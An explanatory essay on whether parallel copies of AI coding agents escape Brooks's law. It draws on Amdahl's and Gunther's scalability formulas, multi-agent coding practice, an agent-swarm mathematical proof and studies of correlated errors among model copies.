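# Would many parallel copies of AI software engineers escape Brooks's law?

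## Brooks's law and what it would mean for AI copies to escape it

Brooks's law is the rule of thumb that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then, in 1964 and 1965, of their operating system, OS/360. The operating system came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) tried to explain why managing software had gone so differently from managing hardware.

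The law matters for AI because of coding agents, which are language models that read and edit code, run commands and work through a task in many steps. A company that has one such agent can run a thousand copies of it if it has enough hardware. All copies share the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), but each has its own conversation and so has different information about the job. Some people expect a thousand copies to build software hundreds of times faster than one, while others expect them to have the same problems as a thousand human programmers. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "escaping" the law would mean.

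### The law and its three causes

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduced it in the second chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". He was criticizing the man-month, the unit managers used to estimate jobs. Cost equals people times months, but progress does so only if the workers can split the task and don't need to talk to each other while doing it, as in picking cotton. Brooks thought software was nothing like this, for three reasons.

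One is ramp-up, the time a newcomer needs to become productive and the time colleagues spend helping. Each new worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Newcomers can't divide this learning among themselves, so the total time it takes rises in proportion to their number. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* also includes under ramp-up the harm newcomers can do while they learn, such as introducing bugs.

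Communication is worse, because it grows faster than the team. If every part of the job needs separate coordination with every other part, a team of n workers has n(n−1)/2 pairs to keep in step. Four workers make 6 pairs, 16 make 120, and 1,000 make 499,500. This is best read as the worst case, because a program split into good modules has far fewer pairs to coordinate. On OS/360, every programmer received the whole project workbook, which grew past 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued instead for splitting the program into modules, publishing how each module connects to the rest, and hiding its insides from everyone but its own programmer. Brooks had called this a "recipe for disaster", but twenty years later, in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) conceded that Parnas had been right.

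The remaining cause is that some work can't be divided. Brooks compared such work to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought debugging was similar, since the next bug often can't be found until someone has fixed the last one. He concluded that the sequential work in a project determines how many months it needs, and the number of independent subtasks determines how many people it can use.

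Brooks worked a small example to show how training new people and redividing the work combine to delay a project. Three programmers have four months for a job of 12 man-months, with a milestone each month, and they reach the first milestone a month late. Nine man-months of work and two months remain, so the manager adds two people. One veteran spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two man-months of work, leaving seven for five people to do in the last month. The team must also redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

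Finishing his arithmetic shows that training alone does not produce that result. Without the newcomers, three people finish at the end of month five. With them, and with training as the only added work, five people finish the remaining seven man-months in 1.4 months, at about month 4.4. For the finish to slip to the end of month five, re-dividing the work and extra testing must take about three more man-months. Now suppose the two newcomers need no training, as some people expect of AI copies, but the three man-months of re-dividing and testing remain. The team again finishes at about month 4.4, which misses the deadline but is earlier than without the newcomers.

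### How well the law holds for people

Researchers have tested the law on human projects, mostly with simulations. Brooks reviewed that work in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*. He gave most weight to a 1991 model by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, which simulates a mid-sized project and includes new staff's learning curve and the extra communication. They found that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it, and that adding them early is much safer. Richard Stutzke got a similar result from a simpler model, which he checked against a real project that slipped midway, doubled its staff and still met its original date. Brooks objected that neither model counts the work of re-dividing the job, which his own example depends on. He stood by the law as the "best zeroth-order approximation to the truth".

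McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, went further. He thought Brooks's month of training was absurd, because three people cannot do so much in two months that a newcomer needs a whole month to learn it. He also argued that most projects start from wildly optimistic schedules, so a project that hires people and then misses its date may never have been able to meet it. In his view the law holds only in the final phase of a project, which managers usually think they have reached long before they have. He relied on argument and typical scenarios, with little data on the effects of adding staff. A post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM goes further still, arguing that the law describes only bad management, since a good manager changes the organisation as the team grows.

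Whether adding people to a late project makes it later is disputed, but there is much better support for the idea that adding people cannot shorten a schedule below some minimum. Barry Boehm studied 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, and fitted a formula in which the cheapest schedule, in months, is 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in man-months. A job of 1,000 man-months would thus take about 25 months. According to Brooks's review, hardly any of the projects succeeded in less than three quarters of the calculated time, whatever the headcount, which would make the minimum for this job about 19 months.

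### Amdahl's law and the universal scalability law

Designers of parallel computers described a similar problem more exactly. They measure speedup, which is the time one worker needs for a job divided by the time N workers need for it. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued that the sequential part of a program limits how much extra processors can speed it up. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), his paper did not contain the equation now called Amdahl's law, which others formalised later.

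The equation takes one step to derive. Let α be the serial fraction, the share of the job that must be done in sequence. If one worker needs time T, then N workers need αT for the serial part and (1−α)T/N for the rest. Dividing T by that sum gives

S(N) = N / (1 + α(N−1)).

As the number of workers N grows, the speedup S(N) approaches 1/α, where α is the serial fraction of the work. A serial fraction of 5% limits the speedup to 20, for any number of workers. Brooks's rule of thumb allots a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If extra workers made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the project would go only 1.2 times as fast.

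Under Amdahl's law extra workers never do harm. Real computer systems often do worse than that and slow down past some number of processors. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added a second term in the 1990s to account for it and called the result the universal scalability law:

S(N) = N / (1 + α(N−1) + βN(N−1)).

Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, tie α to tasks that must queue or take turns, and β to the delay of keeping many local copies of the same data consistent. The β term corresponds to Brooks's channel count, because N workers form N(N−1)/2 pairs and each worker spends time coordinating in proportion to N−1. Adding workers divides the work further but also adds coordination, and at some team size the time saved equals the time added. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational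 Functions*, made the comparison with Brooks's law himself and showed that the best team size is √((1−α)/β), beyond which every added worker slows the job.

The table below uses α = 0.05 and three values of β. These values are illustrative and were not measured on any human or AI team.

| Workers | Speedup, β = 0.001 | Speedup, β = 0.0001 | Speedup, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
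| 31 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 97 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 6.6 | 19.6 |

With β = 0.001, speedup peaks near 9 at about 31 workers. A team of 950 is only as fast as a single worker, and a team of 1,000 is slightly slower. With β ten times smaller, speedup peaks near 14 at about 97 workers. With β = 0, speedup keeps rising with team size but never passes 20. Cutting coordination overhead tenfold therefore roughly triples the best team size but raises the top speed by only about 60%, because serial work becomes the main limit on speed.

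The formula describes a team that is already up and running, so it has no term for ramp-up. It also leaves out the quality of the work, and it treats α and β as fixed, although better modules or better tools would change both.

### How several agents work on one codebase

Programmers keep a codebase, the full set of a program's source files, in a version control system, most often Git, which records every change. Parallel agents use version control too. Often a planner agent divides the job into tasks, and worker agents carry out one task each. Each worker edits its own copy of the files, so its unfinished changes don't break another worker's program. It saves its changes on a branch, a separate line of development that starts from the main version as it was when the branch was created. When the worker finishes, it submits the branch, automated tests run on it, and a person or another agent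 may review it. Version control then merges the branch into the main version.

By that time other workers may have merged changes. If two workers edited the same lines, the system stops and reports a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve. A semantic conflict is harder to notice. For example, one agent might change a timer function to expect milliseconds instead of seconds, while another agent, in a different file, adds a call that passes seconds. The edits don't overlap, so they merge without a warning, but the program is now wrong, and only a test that runs the new call will show it.

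Separate working copies therefore let agents ignore each other while they write, but the agents then have to reconcile their changes when they merge. This work is close to what Holtman and Gunther represent with β, the overhead of keeping local copies consistent.

The serial fraction α is above zero wherever all agents must pass through one point, such as a planner, a single human reviewer or a merge queue that tests one change at a time. Gunther models such a point as one repairman serving many machines, where α is the repair time divided by the time for a full cycle of work and repair. An agent that writes for 19 minutes and then needs one minute at the merge queue has α = 1/20. The queue can pass at most one change a minute, and a lone agent produces one every 20 minutes, so the ceiling on speedup is again 20. Amdahl's law is the worst case in this model, in which all the agents reach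 the queue at the same time. Staggered arrivals bring a team closer to the ceiling but do not raise it.

In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, the programmer who blogs as mempko applied the formula to his own work. He runs about four agents, each on a separate repository, and put α at 0.12 and β at 0.032. With those values, four agents give a speedup of 2.29 over one agent and eight give 2.20. The agents hardly touch each other's code, so nearly all of β comes from his own effort in switching between them. He estimated α from his records but chose β without measuring it, and he calculated the speedup for eight agents rather than observing it. His post illustrates the formula clearly but is weak evidence about agents. Stronger evidence has to come from tests that run teams of different sizes on the same job.

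### Three things that "escape" can mean

People arguing over whether AI copies escape Brooks's law often have different claims in mind. The formulas make it possible to distinguish these claims.

- **Slowdown:** adding workers makes the project finish later than it would have without them. This is Brooks's law proper. It needs either a coordination cost that outgrows the gain (β above zero and a team past its best size) or a ramp-up cost too large to recover in the time left. Copies escape it if adding one never delays the finish.
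- **Diminishing returns:** each added worker helps less than the one before. Any α or β above zero is enough to cause it. Copies escape it only if speedup stays proportional to their number, so that a thousand copies finish a job a thousand times as fast as one.
- **A ceiling:** no number of workers gets the speedup past some fixed value. Any α above zero is enough, and Boehm's floor on schedules is a version of it for people. Copies escape it if speedup keeps growing without limit, however slowly.

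Copies could escape some of these and remain subject to others. If speedup grew as the square root of the number of copies, a hundred copies would work ten times as fast as one, and ten thousand would work a hundred times as fast. Adding copies would never slow the work, and speedup would have no ceiling, but the returns would diminish steeply. With α = 0.05 and β = 0, copies escape Brooks's law in the strict sense, because adding more never slows the job down. But going from 100 copies to 1,000 raises the speedup only from 16.8 to 19.6, so the extra 900 may not be worth paying for.

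McConnell's question of "later than what" applies to AI copies as well. A project with added copies should be compared with the same project without them, rather than with its planned date. The size of the job also has to stay fixed, because John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and if the parallel part of the work grows with the number of workers, output grows almost in proportion. His case fits a thousand copies that each build a separate program, while Brooks's law concerns copies that are all trying to finish one program by a deadline.

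## The case that copied AI engineers escape the law

People who expect AI copies to escape Brooks's law start from how easily a company can make them. Dwarkesh Patel gave the fullest version of the argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He had in mind firms staffed and managed entirely by AI systems that are much more capable than today's coding agents and can do basically anything a human can. He was only "25% sure" that such firms would work roughly as he described. Patel does not mention Brooks, but the advantages he lists match Brooks's causes of delay fairly well. Others have since made parts of the same case about existing systems.

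### Skill that comes with the weights

Patel thinks that hiring and training limit firms more than anything else. He imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each with the skill, judgment and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down) of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its best-known engineers. The firm pays for the training once, however many copies it runs, so it could afford to teach them more than any person has time to learn, including the details of every system and codebase it relies on.

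If this works, it removes a large part of ramp-up, because training two thousand copies costs no more than training two. But newcomers also have to learn a project's goals and plan of work, which change while the project runs. The weights hold only what the model saw during training, so each copy has to read the team's later decisions for itself. This part of ramp-up still grows with the number of copies.

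Copying skill does not affect the other two causes. A copy of Jeff Dean would still need to know what the other copies were changing, and would still have to fix one bug before it could find the next.

### Copying whole teams

Patel would copy teams as well as individuals, so that a small group that has worked well together, such as the early staff of SpaceX, could take on a thousand projects at once. He draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen's answer was that corporations are made of people, who are not interchangeable, so a company cannot reproduce what makes it good and may not even keep it as it ages. Patel thinks a firm made of AI models could reproduce it.

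A copied team would skip the ramp-up time that individually copied engineers still need to learn each other's habits and settle who does what. But in Patel's example each team has its own project, and Brooks's law doesn't hold back even human teams in that arrangement.

Suppose ten copies of an eight-person team join one program. If all 80 members have to coordinate with one another, they form 3,160 pairs. If each team keeps to its own module and sends one member to deal with the other teams, there are 280 pairs inside the teams and 45 between them. This cuts the number of pairs by about 90%, but the reduction comes from dividing the program into modules, as Parnas advised, and human teams can do the same. Someone also has to choose the ten modules before the teams can start, and copying does not shorten that sequential work.

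### Copies that can read everything

The argument that copies escape Brooks's law depends most on communication, the burden that grows fastest with team size in Brooks's account. Patel expects copies to share their internal numerical states directly instead of putting them into words, which would nearly eliminate miscommunication. A central model would keep learning from its copies through summaries, shared states or direct edits to its weights. Copies of a single manager could then review every code change and keep the whole firm on one plan.

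He adds that the copies, unlike employees, would not pursue their own interests. This would help a firm, but it has little to do with Brooks's law, since none of the three causes depends on disloyalty. The programmers of OS/360 would have needed their huge project workbook even if they had all wanted the same thing.

Even when messages are accurate, the recipient still has to read them. If each of 1,000 copies reads everything the others write, each one reads 999 times as much as it writes. Models read quickly, but they can take in only a limited amount of text at once (the context window), and a large team would soon write more than that. A shared summary cuts the reading, but someone has to decide what to leave out. In a footnote, Patel himself raises the possibility that agents might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because a narrow channel forces them to compress what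 they know into something useful.

Merging what copies learn into the weights would get around the limits of the context window. If it worked as Patel describes, it would remove most of the communication overhead and much of the ramp-up that remains after skill is copied. It would not shorten sequential work. It also needs models that keep learning from one another on the job, while the coding agents described so far run on weights fixed during training.

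### A workforce that grows with the hardware

In *Self-Defining Systems*, Anderson, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington make a similar argument about nearer-term systems and coin the term "scalable agency" for the idea. They argue that human engineering capacity grows more slowly than headcount, whereas a workforce of agents can "in theory" expand almost at once with the available computing power. They want to use such a workforce to build data-centre software. Thousands of agents would explore different designs in parallel and reject the bad ones early, and the workforce would shrink as the design settled.

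Instant hiring would help with timing, because a manager who can have any number of workers on the first day has less reason to add them late. In simulations by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, adding workers early was much safer. Instant hiring alone does not answer Brooks, though, because his example already lets the two newcomers start as soon as the manager wants them.

Copies are also well suited to exploring many designs, since agents that try rival ideas hardly need to talk to each other. Communication matters again once the team has picked a design and has to build it. The open research challenges that Anderson and colleagues list include how agents should share context and how a changing population of them can make consistent decisions.

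Their early results do not test a large workforce. They had coding agents build two LLM runtimes, which run a language model and serve its answers. The first took 35 days to build and produced about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) per second, close to the 1,760 of nano-vLLM, a human-written system. The second took two days and reached 1,200.

Anderson and colleagues credit much of the faster pace to a document in which the agent recorded its past deployment failures and their solutions. With this document, the agent deployed on a new machine in about 6 minutes without a human, down from about 90 minutes with one. The second runtime was also simpler by design, and it ran more slowly. These results are decent evidence that written notes can shorten ramp-up, but the team did not compare different numbers of agents. People still set the goals, divided up the architecture and designed the tests,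 so any delay in those decisions would hold up every agent.

### Doing without the extra people

The most confident claim appeared in Fortune in May 2026, when *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* (Casado and Nagaraj, 2026) stated that AI "repeals" Brooks's law. Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and the coding company Cursor, two of the article's three main examples of success. Abhishek Nagaraj is a professor at Berkeley's business school. They argue that companies now improve AI models mainly by adding data and computing power, which small teams can do, so companies can spend more to increase output without the coordination problems of a large staff. They cite Andreessen Horowitz's internal data, in which the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per full-time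 employee as other software and technology companies.

Even if all of this is right, it is a different claim from the headline's. A company that does not need more engineers avoids Brooks's law, but all three causes would still apply if it hired them. Revenue per employee depends on prices and demand, so it cannot show whether adding a worker speeds up a project. Casado and Nagaraj also accept that Brooks was right about traditional software, and they limit their claim to companies that build AI models.

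*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, also predicts small teams, but for the opposite reason. In its model, agents multiply each engineer's output, which gives everyone else more work to integrate, so adding a person requires more coordination as the agents improve. It suggests that five engineers with agents could match fifty without them. Five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so the smaller team would need much less communication, but the team sizes illustrate the model and do not come from a measured comparison.

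### Training agents to cooperate

In the arguments above, copies coordinate well because they are digital. A newer argument is that companies can train models to coordinate. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has said in interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to reach objectives together.

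Brown said this was very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Developers often compensated by imposing a fixed hierarchy, whereas the newer agents organise themselves for each task. He did not explain in detail what had changed, saying only that the models had become more general and more powerful.

This kind of training could teach agents what to report, whom to ask and when to leave each other alone, which would lower β, the communication term in Gunther's formula. Agents might also learn to split a job more finely, which would lower the serial fraction α. Lowering β will probably be easier, but serial work limits how much speed that can add.

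Practice may also carry over poorly to large software projects, since training needs tasks that a computer can score, and the goals of such projects are seldom that clear.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most striking example of agents working together is a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that about 10,000 concurrent agents running an unreleased model settled a question open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents constructed a flow that does, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

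OpenAI gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to work from. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

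During this work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That averages about 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents, or about three an hour, with roughly 48,000 tokens of output per message. These averages are rough because other groups also worked on the problem, but they suggest that the agents spent most of their effort working alone. No agent could have fit everything the others wrote in its context window.

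The computer check gives mathematicians good reason to think the proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the Lean code states the question mathematicians meant to ask, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that no refereed independent verification existed as of 12 September. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

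Outside mathematicians have begun to work through the argument. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote one part of it more readably and called OpenAI's work a major advance. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covers the rest. The result applies only to the versions of the problem that allow an outside force. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), most people mean the versions without one. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

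Even a fully accepted proof would be little evidence of how well 10,000 agents would work on one codebase. A search for a proof needs only one success, and failed attempts do no harm because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. In a codebase, a bad change that gets past the tests stays in the program and can break other agents' work.

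Mathematical results also combine more safely than code does. Once an agent has proved an intermediate result, the others can use it without knowing how the proof works, and nothing they prove later can make it false. In a program, another agent can change a function's units from seconds to milliseconds and break the code that calls it. The task itself therefore removed much of the communication burden that Brooks worried about. Some sequential work remained, because nobody could finish the Lean version before the proof existed.

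It is also unclear how much the number of agents mattered. Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and attributed most of the result to the model's strength. In October, OpenAI released 372 more groups of mathematical results, nearly all from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

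Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the 10,000 agents cost several million dollars. That is hundreds of dollars per agent, whereas Patel expected an extra copy to cost pennies. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A team of 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because of the expense.

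## The case that the law still applies to them

People who think Brooks's law will hold for AI copies mostly accept that the copies are cheap and skilled, but argue that a team also has to spread information, agree on decisions and keep to one design. Parts of their four arguments would apply to any workers, while other parts describe weaknesses of current models that better training might remove.

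### Each copy knows only part of the project

Because copies don't share a conversation, a worker starts with only the planner's instructions and has to look up everything else. The planner may have spent an hour reading code and talking to the user, and little of what it learned reaches the worker.

Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, illustrated the problem in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) with a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. In his example, a planning agent splits the task between two other agents, called subagents. It asks one for a moving background with green pipes and the other for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird, and a third agent has to combine them. Yan thought that forwarding the user's original request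 to the subagents would not be enough, because the planner's decisions also depend on the rest of its conversation and on what it found while working. He concluded that agents should share their full histories, not only single messages.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same problem in Anthropic's web research tool, in which a lead agent sends out several subagents at once. The lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic got better results by teaching the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear limits to its task. Anthropic also found that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15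 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent.

The usual answer is longer context windows, which let a model work with less of a summary, and shared files, where a team can keep its plan, to-do list and decisions for every agent to read. A new copy can also start from the entire conversation of an existing one, which people cannot do. In *Multi-Agents*, a follow-up written ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) reports that when a smaller model consults a stronger one, Cognition gives the stronger model the entire conversation, since a partial account might leave out something it needs.

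But giving every copy more to read leads to context rot, in which a model's work gets worse as its conversation grows long. Cognition found that its reviewing agent works best when it shares no history with the agent that wrote the code, and Yan thinks context rot is part of the reason. Copies that start from the same conversation also begin to differ as soon as they take up separate tasks, and then they have to report to each other. Yan says current agents do this badly. They delegate as if the agents they start already had the same information, and subagents don't pass on discoveries that would change another subagent's work unless developers work to make them do so.

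Workers with separate memories have to share information, so this part of the argument applies to both people and future models. It would no longer apply only if copies could merge what they learn, as Patel imagines. The failure to pass on discoveries is a weakness of current models, and Yan attributes it to training that never required them to share what they found.

### Copies working apart make choices that clash

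Two workers with the same instructions may still make different choices about whatever the instructions leave open. Yan wrote in 2025, "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Even if both subagents in his example read the full request, one might draw the bird in a style that doesn't match the other's background. In business software, these choices might be how to store a date or what to do when a payment fails. Workers rarely write such choices down, because they often don't notice making them.

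The expected number of clashes grows with the number of pairs of tasks. If any two tasks have a 1% chance of containing choices that clash, ten tasks form 45 pairs and would produce about one clash in every two projects. A hundred tasks form 4,950 pairs and would produce about 50 clashes per project. The 1% is invented, and good modules would lower it, but the number of pairs grows the same way as Brooks's count of communication channels.

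Yan recommended in 2025 that one agent do all the work in sequence, with another model compressing its history when the conversation became too long. Human engineers can resolve conflicting changes by talking, but he thought that agents of the time could not do this much more reliably than a single agent could work alone. He wrote that teams of agents produced only "fragile systems" that year, but he expected the problem to go away as agents got better at communicating with people.

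By April 2026 he had partly changed his mind. Cognition now puts several agents on one task, but usually one writes the code and the others review it, search the codebase or give advice. He reports that swarms of agents writing in parallel are still rarely used in practice, and he calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". He is not persuaded by the well-known demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a C compiler, because those projects had a simple test of success and most software does not.

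Devin now also has a manager agent, which divides a large job among child agents and combines their results. Yan has in mind jobs such as a feature that takes ten separate changes or a migration that touches a dozen services. This looks like parallel writing in larger pieces, so his rule that only one agent should write is less strict than it sounds. He gives no measurements comparing the manager and its child agents with a single agent on the same job. The podcast Latent Space reports that Devin's share of the commits (saved changes) in Cognition's repositories rose from 16% to 80%. That figure reflects how much code the agents write, and it could have risen just as far if each agent had worked alone.

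A planner can prevent some clashes by settling shared decisions before the workers start, but it cannot foresee all of them. Yan found that managers also tend to give overly detailed orders, which backfires when they don't know the codebase well. Workers could also learn to recognise which of their choices affect others and ask before making them. According to Brown, OpenAI hopes to teach this kind of skill by training models alongside other agents.

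Unspoken choices cause problems for any workers building parts of the same thing. The problem specific to the models of 2025 was that they could not reliably resolve their differences by discussing them, and this part of the argument has weakened the most since then.

### Much of a program is one connected design

Brooks thought a program should look as if one mind had designed it, even if many people built it. He called this conceptual integrity. In *The Mythical Agent-Month*, Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, argues that conceptual integrity becomes harder to keep when agents write the code. He runs several agents in parallel himself, uses more than 10 billion tokens a month and hardly writes code by hand any more.

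McKinney uses a distinction from Brooks's 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Essential complexity belongs to the problem a program solves, while accidental complexity comes from the tools and processes people use to build it. McKinney finds agents excellent at handling accidental complexity through tasks such as refactoring and writing tests. They do worse at design problems, which often have no precedent in their training data, and they can't reliably tell the two kinds of complexity apart. As a result, they propose elaborate solutions to simple problems and add defensive code that real programs rarely need.

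In two of his projects, agents began to get lost in the code that earlier agents had written once it reached around 100,000 lines. Cleaning up helps, but he thinks a codebase written by agents always ends up larger and more complicated than one written by people. At Posit, a company that makes data-science software, he and his colleagues have seen agents struggle much more in codebases of over a million lines.

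McKinney also cites Conway's law, the observation that a program's structure tends to resemble the communication structure of the organisation that built it. He asks what a "team" would build if its members had no lasting memory and no shared understanding of the system. He writes that separate agent sessions can already produce contradictory plans, which people then have to reconcile.

Much of this could happen with one agent that worked for long enough, so it is only partial evidence about the effect of adding agents. It bears on Brooks's law because somebody has to keep the design in mind and judge how each change fits it, which adds to the share of the work that can't be done in parallel. A bloated codebase also lengthens ramp-up because each new copy has more to read.

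Anthropic's June 2025 post suggests that coding is harder to divide among agents than research. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, Anthropic's team of agents split up the list and found them, while a single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. Running agents and searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But Anthropic added that most coding tasks involve "fewer truly parallelizable tasks than research", and that agents were "not yet great" at coordinating in real time. It made these remarks in passing and gave no measurements on coding. The remark about coordination describes the models of that time, when Anthropic's best team consisted of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The remark about coding describes the work itself, so better models would not by themselves make it out of date.

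Brooks proposed that human teams let a "chief surgeon" make the design decisions, with specialists in support. A planner agent could fill that role for copies, and a long context window might let it keep more of the program in view than a person can. Better modules would also help, because they leave fewer decisions that affect everyone. But mempko notes that if every part were independent, they would be separate programs and not a system. He advises giving two tasks to one agent, or running them in sequence, if they would need constant communication.

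Some parts of a program depend on one another, and this constrains any set of workers, human or AI. How many parts do so varies with the program and its designer. The bloat and the trouble at 100,000 lines are problems with current models, and McKinney says they may look "charmingly quaint in two years". He is more confident that deciding what to build will stay hard even with a flawless coding agent, though he admits that he may be trying to justify his own continued relevance. If he is right, human judgement remains a separate serial step.

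### Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes

A million copies of Jeff Dean would all have the same blind spots. This matters when copies check each other's work, vote on an answer or search for different solutions, because a second copy is then useful only if it does something the first did not.

Statisticians have a formula for how much numbers add when errors are shared. Suppose N workers each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their answers is then as accurate as averaging

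N / (1 + ρ(N−1))

independent answers. This is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the serial fraction, and the ceiling is 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between two answers by the same small model to estimation questions. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and a million would be worth hardly more. Answers by two different models had a correlation of 0.591, which raises the ceiling only to 1.7.

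A similar pattern appears when agents vote on questions with definite answers. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents. With voting, two agents with different models and personas (prompts such as "You are a careful logician") scored 67.7%, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%.

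Their explanation is that a team's useful size is the number K of independent lines of evidence it has. If each line has a chance c of supplying evidence that is still missing, at most a share (1−c)^K of the original uncertainty remains, so an extra agent that repeats an existing line of reasoning adds nothing. They estimated K from how similar the agents' written reasoning was. On one benchmark, teams of identical agents had about 1.2 independent lines of evidence, and the most varied teams had about 1.5. The study used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters). Its baseline was the average of three models rather than the best, so part of the gain may come from including a better model.

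Programs written by language models also tend to fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest problems several times each, then had groups of solutions vote on the output. With five solutions, voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently. When all five came from the same model, it was 24%. Solutions failed together even more often on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

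People who write programs separately also make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared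 in all three languages.

Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a trio would usually outvote. But in nearly a third of the possible trios, two members shared a fault and outvoted the third.

In all these experiments the workers did the same task, but copies that build different modules don't need to be independent of each other. Shared habits may even help them, since two copies that would choose the same date format don't need to discuss it. Correlated mistakes therefore do little to weaken the case for dividing up a job, but they do make copies less useful as reviewers. They also weaken the claim that thousands of agents could explore thousands of designs, since many of those designs would be similar.

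Yan disputes the point about reviewers, arguing that two agents with the same model are less alike than one person both writing and reviewing the code, because the agents' behaviour depends on their context. Devin's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. This is good evidence that a fresh context catches mistakes, but the figures leave out mistakes that both agents miss, including any caused by shared blind spots.

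The other response, mixing models on purpose, helps somewhat. Mixed groups in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues got 44% of the possible gain from voting, compared with 24% for groups of five from one model, while varying the prompts made almost no difference. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must work out what their teammates know. Four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate 7.5% of the time, against 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, although the mixed group's members were less accurate individually. Yan reports "real gains" on the trickiest problems from pairing Claude with GPT, but gives no figures.

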